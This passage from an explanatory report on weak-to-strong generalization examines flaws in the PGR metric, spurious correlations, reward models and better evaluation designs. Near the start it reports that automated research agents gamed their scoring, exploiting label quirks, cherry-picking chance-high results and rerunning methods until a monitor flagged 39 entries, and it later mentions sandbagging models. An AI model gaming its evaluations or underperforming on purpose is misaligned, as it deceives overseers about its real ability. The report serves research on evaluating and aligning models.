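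The agents also exploited the scoring. On the mathematics and coding tasks, some found ways to predict the correct labels without using either the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. Others used the scores they received to pick out results that were high by chance. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the old ones were blocked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, so they do not account for the 0.97.

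These tricks matter because PGR measures only final accuracy. A student that learned to recognise a quirk of the dataset can get the same score as one that learned to judge replies well. Testing on data from another source may not reveal the difference, since some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test data meant to be unfamiliar.

Repeated testing can raise a score without any dishonesty. Suppose chance differences between training runs change a student's accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 100 equally good students would then score about 2.5 points above the average. If the teacher and ceiling are 10 points apart, this would add about 0.25 to the PGR. Anthropic's agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues describe their test set as effectively a validation set, which is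 data used to choose between methods. The transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97, although the changes to settings allowed some adaptation of the methods.

The problem persisted in a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop ways to correct faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score.

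### A ceiling that depends on the training

A PGR close to 1 does not show that the student is doing all it can, because the ceiling is the score of one model after one kind of training on one set of correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.9. If a better training method raised the ceiling to 90%, the same student's PGR would be only 0.6. In a chess experiment described earlier, a student trained on filtered weak labels solved more puzzles than one trained on correct labels, so the ceiling was not the best the model could do.

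The ceiling can even be lower than the teacher. This happens in the mathematical model from Yao and colleagues, described earlier, when a student without useful pretraining tries to learn a hard concept. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling model 55% and the weakly trained student 50%. Then

PGR = (50 − 60) / (55 − 60) = 2

which looks like an extraordinary success, although the student is 10 points worse than its teacher. Researchers can avoid this confusion by publishing all three scores, along with the student's score before training.

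Chen and colleagues use a measure that needs no ceiling model. They divide the student's improvement over the untrained model by the gap between that model's score and a perfect score. A student that rises from 60% to 78% has gained 18 of a possible 40 points, which gives 0.45. This measure doesn't depend on how well anyone trained a ceiling model, but a perfect score may be out of reach for any model.

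### Serious errors behind a good average

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Imagine a model that reviews 10,000 changes to a company's software and decides whether each is safe to release. Only 200 of the changes involve a subtle security risk, and a wrong decision on one of these could expose customers' data. Most of the others are routine, and a wrong decision on one of those wastes a few minutes.

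| | Errors on 9,800 routine changes | Errors on 200 risky changes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2,040 | 60 | 79% |
| Student | 90 | 110 | 98% |
| Ceiling model | 90 | 10 | 99% |

The student recovered 19 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.95. On routine changes, its PGR is 1. On risky changes, the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 45% and the ceiling model 95%, so the student's PGR is −1. If an error on a risky change does 100 times as much harm as an error on a routine one, the student does more total harm than its teacher, even though it makes less than a tenth as many mistakes.

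A student could end up like this by learning a rule that usually works, such as "changes that pass every test are safe". *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies such misleading associations. In its example, photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. It then makes mistakes on the less common photographs of cows on sand or camels on grass.

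Their theory compares the minority's share of the data that trained the teacher with its share of the data that the teacher labels for the student. When these shares are equal, the student outperforms its teacher, given enough weak labels. When they differ, the student may do worse than its teacher however many labels it has. In the simplest case, where teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways, the student's error from the misleading association is proportional to the square of the difference between the two shares. The teacher's error from that association is proportional to the square of the difference between the minority's share of the teacher's training data and its share of the test data.

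Suppose minority cases make up 40% of the teacher's training data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The teacher's error from the association is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01, and the student's to (0.1 − 0.4)², or 0.09, which is nine times as large. The student may still make fewer errors of other kinds, so its total error is not always higher than the teacher's.

Experiments with image classifiers on four datasets followed the same pattern. When the teacher's training data contained few minority cases, giving the student more balanced data reduced the student's gain over the teacher. Adding many rare situations to a successor's training data may therefore help less than a developer expects if the earlier model that labels them was trained on few of them.

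Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy in retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident. On a dataset of birds photographed against land and water, this raised average accuracy by about 7% and accuracy on the worst group by about 21%, compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. The average understated the improvement on the worst group, and it can hide harm to a group in the same way.

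### Tuning with answers that a developer would not have

Anthropic's researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, but the server used those labels to calculate every PGR it returned. The agents used these scores to decide which ideas to pursue and which settings to keep. The finished method may run without correct labels, but finding it required them, so a developer with only weak supervision for a new kind of task could not repeat the search.

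The method could stop working without anyone noticing. Canavan and colleagues showed how this could happen with methods that use no labels for the task, though they did not test weak-to-strong training itself. They took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a remark that someone agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution made little difference, probably because tense affects language models much less than a person's opinion does.

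They also tested whether methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when almost all the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. They measured how often a method rated a malicious sequence more suspicious than a safe one; guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method exceeded 75%. It had learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

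Developers should therefore test such a method on data with the awkward features of the intended task, such as rare threats, misleading cues and questions with no definite answer.

### From judging replies to training on the judgements

In all three tasks in Anthropic's study, the student had to classify answers. To align an assistant, a developer would use such judgements as rewards, and training would then also encourage anything the classifier scores highly by mistake.

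Even rare mistakes can matter. Suppose a classifier judges 99% of replies sensibly but gives its highest scores to the 1% that flatter the user with a falsehood. If a model writes 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of keeping a flattering falsehood. Reinforcement learning similarly favours high-scoring replies, over many rounds.

A perfectly accurate classifier can also train a model slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly can lead to arbitrarily slow improvement, while a much less accurate one leads to fast improvement. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but fast training also needs large enough gaps between them. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a good, a mediocre or a bad reply. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.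 The order is right, but the good reply is only 0.01 above the average, so training makes it more common only slowly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1. It ranks the bad reply above the mediocre one, but the good reply is 0.63 above the average and soon becomes more common.

A full test would therefore train an assistant on the weakly supervised judgements and have people or reliable programs assess its replies. The assistant would also have to behave the same way in the test as in use. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that weak supervision can restore the performance of a student trained to underperform, provided the student cannot tell training from deployment.

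### Domains that nobody tuned on

The simplest improvement is to test a finished method only once, on a subject that played no part in its development. Wen and colleagues recommend using several domains during the search and new datasets afterwards. New domains matter outside automated research too. In experiments described earlier, Jeon and colleagues found that unfamiliar kinds of image could leave a student worse than its teacher.

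Chen and colleagues built their study around such tests. For each of ten faults, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the questions. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so high scores on some benchmarks could not make up for no progress on another. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

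The researchers then tested the results on a hidden benchmark, in conversations where another AI model tried to provoke the fault, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, none of which the agents had optimised for. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The small models mostly learned from their own output, so these were not weak-to-strong experiments, but the same design would suit such experiments.

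Even this design missed some losses of general ability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced it, but with only 200 test questions on following instructions, they could not detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed this check, although their scores on that test fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

Tests should also cover a range of difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the whole range. A single score could hide a method's failure on hard questions, where a weak teacher needs the most help, if the method works on easy ones.

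### Human teachers of known skill

Small models make different mistakes from people, so a test with human teachers would be closer to the problem weak-to-strong research is meant to address. Researchers could first measure each person's accuracy on questions with known answers, then have the same people label new questions for the student. For comparison, a model with the same accuracy could label those questions for a second copy of the student. If the two students scored differently, the likely reason would be the kind of errors in the labels, since the number of errors was the same.

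The task has to be one that people do badly but that has a known answer, such as guessing a blogger's gender. Wen and colleagues found that giving a model human annotators' labels as examples did not bring out its full ability. In an online discussion, Wen suggested other such tasks, including predicting research results and recognising what a piece of writing implies.

Predicting research results has a further advantage if the experiments are still under way, because nobody knows the answers yet. Researchers could train a student on scientists' recorded forecasts and then wait for the results. The student's pretraining data could not contain the answers, and the people tuning the method could not know them. But a test that takes months to score cannot guide hundreds of experiments a week.

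### Real pairs of successive models

Chen and colleagues also tried an arrangement close to one generation training the next. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability). The early version had received some initial training on good conduct but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

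In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best had about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. It brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training.

This is promising for developers, because a slightly weaker model achieved most of the released model's score with very little data. But the 65% came from the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, so some of the result may be luck or overfitting. The capability gap was small, and the audit covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure. The researchers also did not test whether the good behaviour would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

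A stronger test would start with three copies of the same new base model. One would learn from the earlier model, one from human experts, and one from neither. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning. Researchers would measure their conduct before and after it, with an audit that nobody had used to choose the training data. This would be expensive at full scale, but a developer could begin with smaller models from two successive generations.

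### Abilities absent from pretraining

The hardest condition to reproduce is a student with an ability that its pretraining data never demonstrated. One approach is to compare checkpoints saved during pretraining, as Yao and colleagues did. In their theoretical work on three types of artificial neuron, they could guarantee success only if the student's initial direction was within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right one. In simulations, starting within about 50 degrees was often enough, while a random start is almost exactly 90 degrees away.

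However, an early checkpoint lacks the ability altogether, whereas the superhuman model of concern would have acquired it in some other way. Researchers could imitate the superhuman case with a newly invented game. A model would learn the game by playing against itself, with a program keeping score, until it was better than any person or weaker model. A weak player would then label positions as good or bad, and the strong model would learn to judge positions from those labels. If the game were small enough for a program to solve completely, the researchers could check every judgement, including those that no human player could assess.
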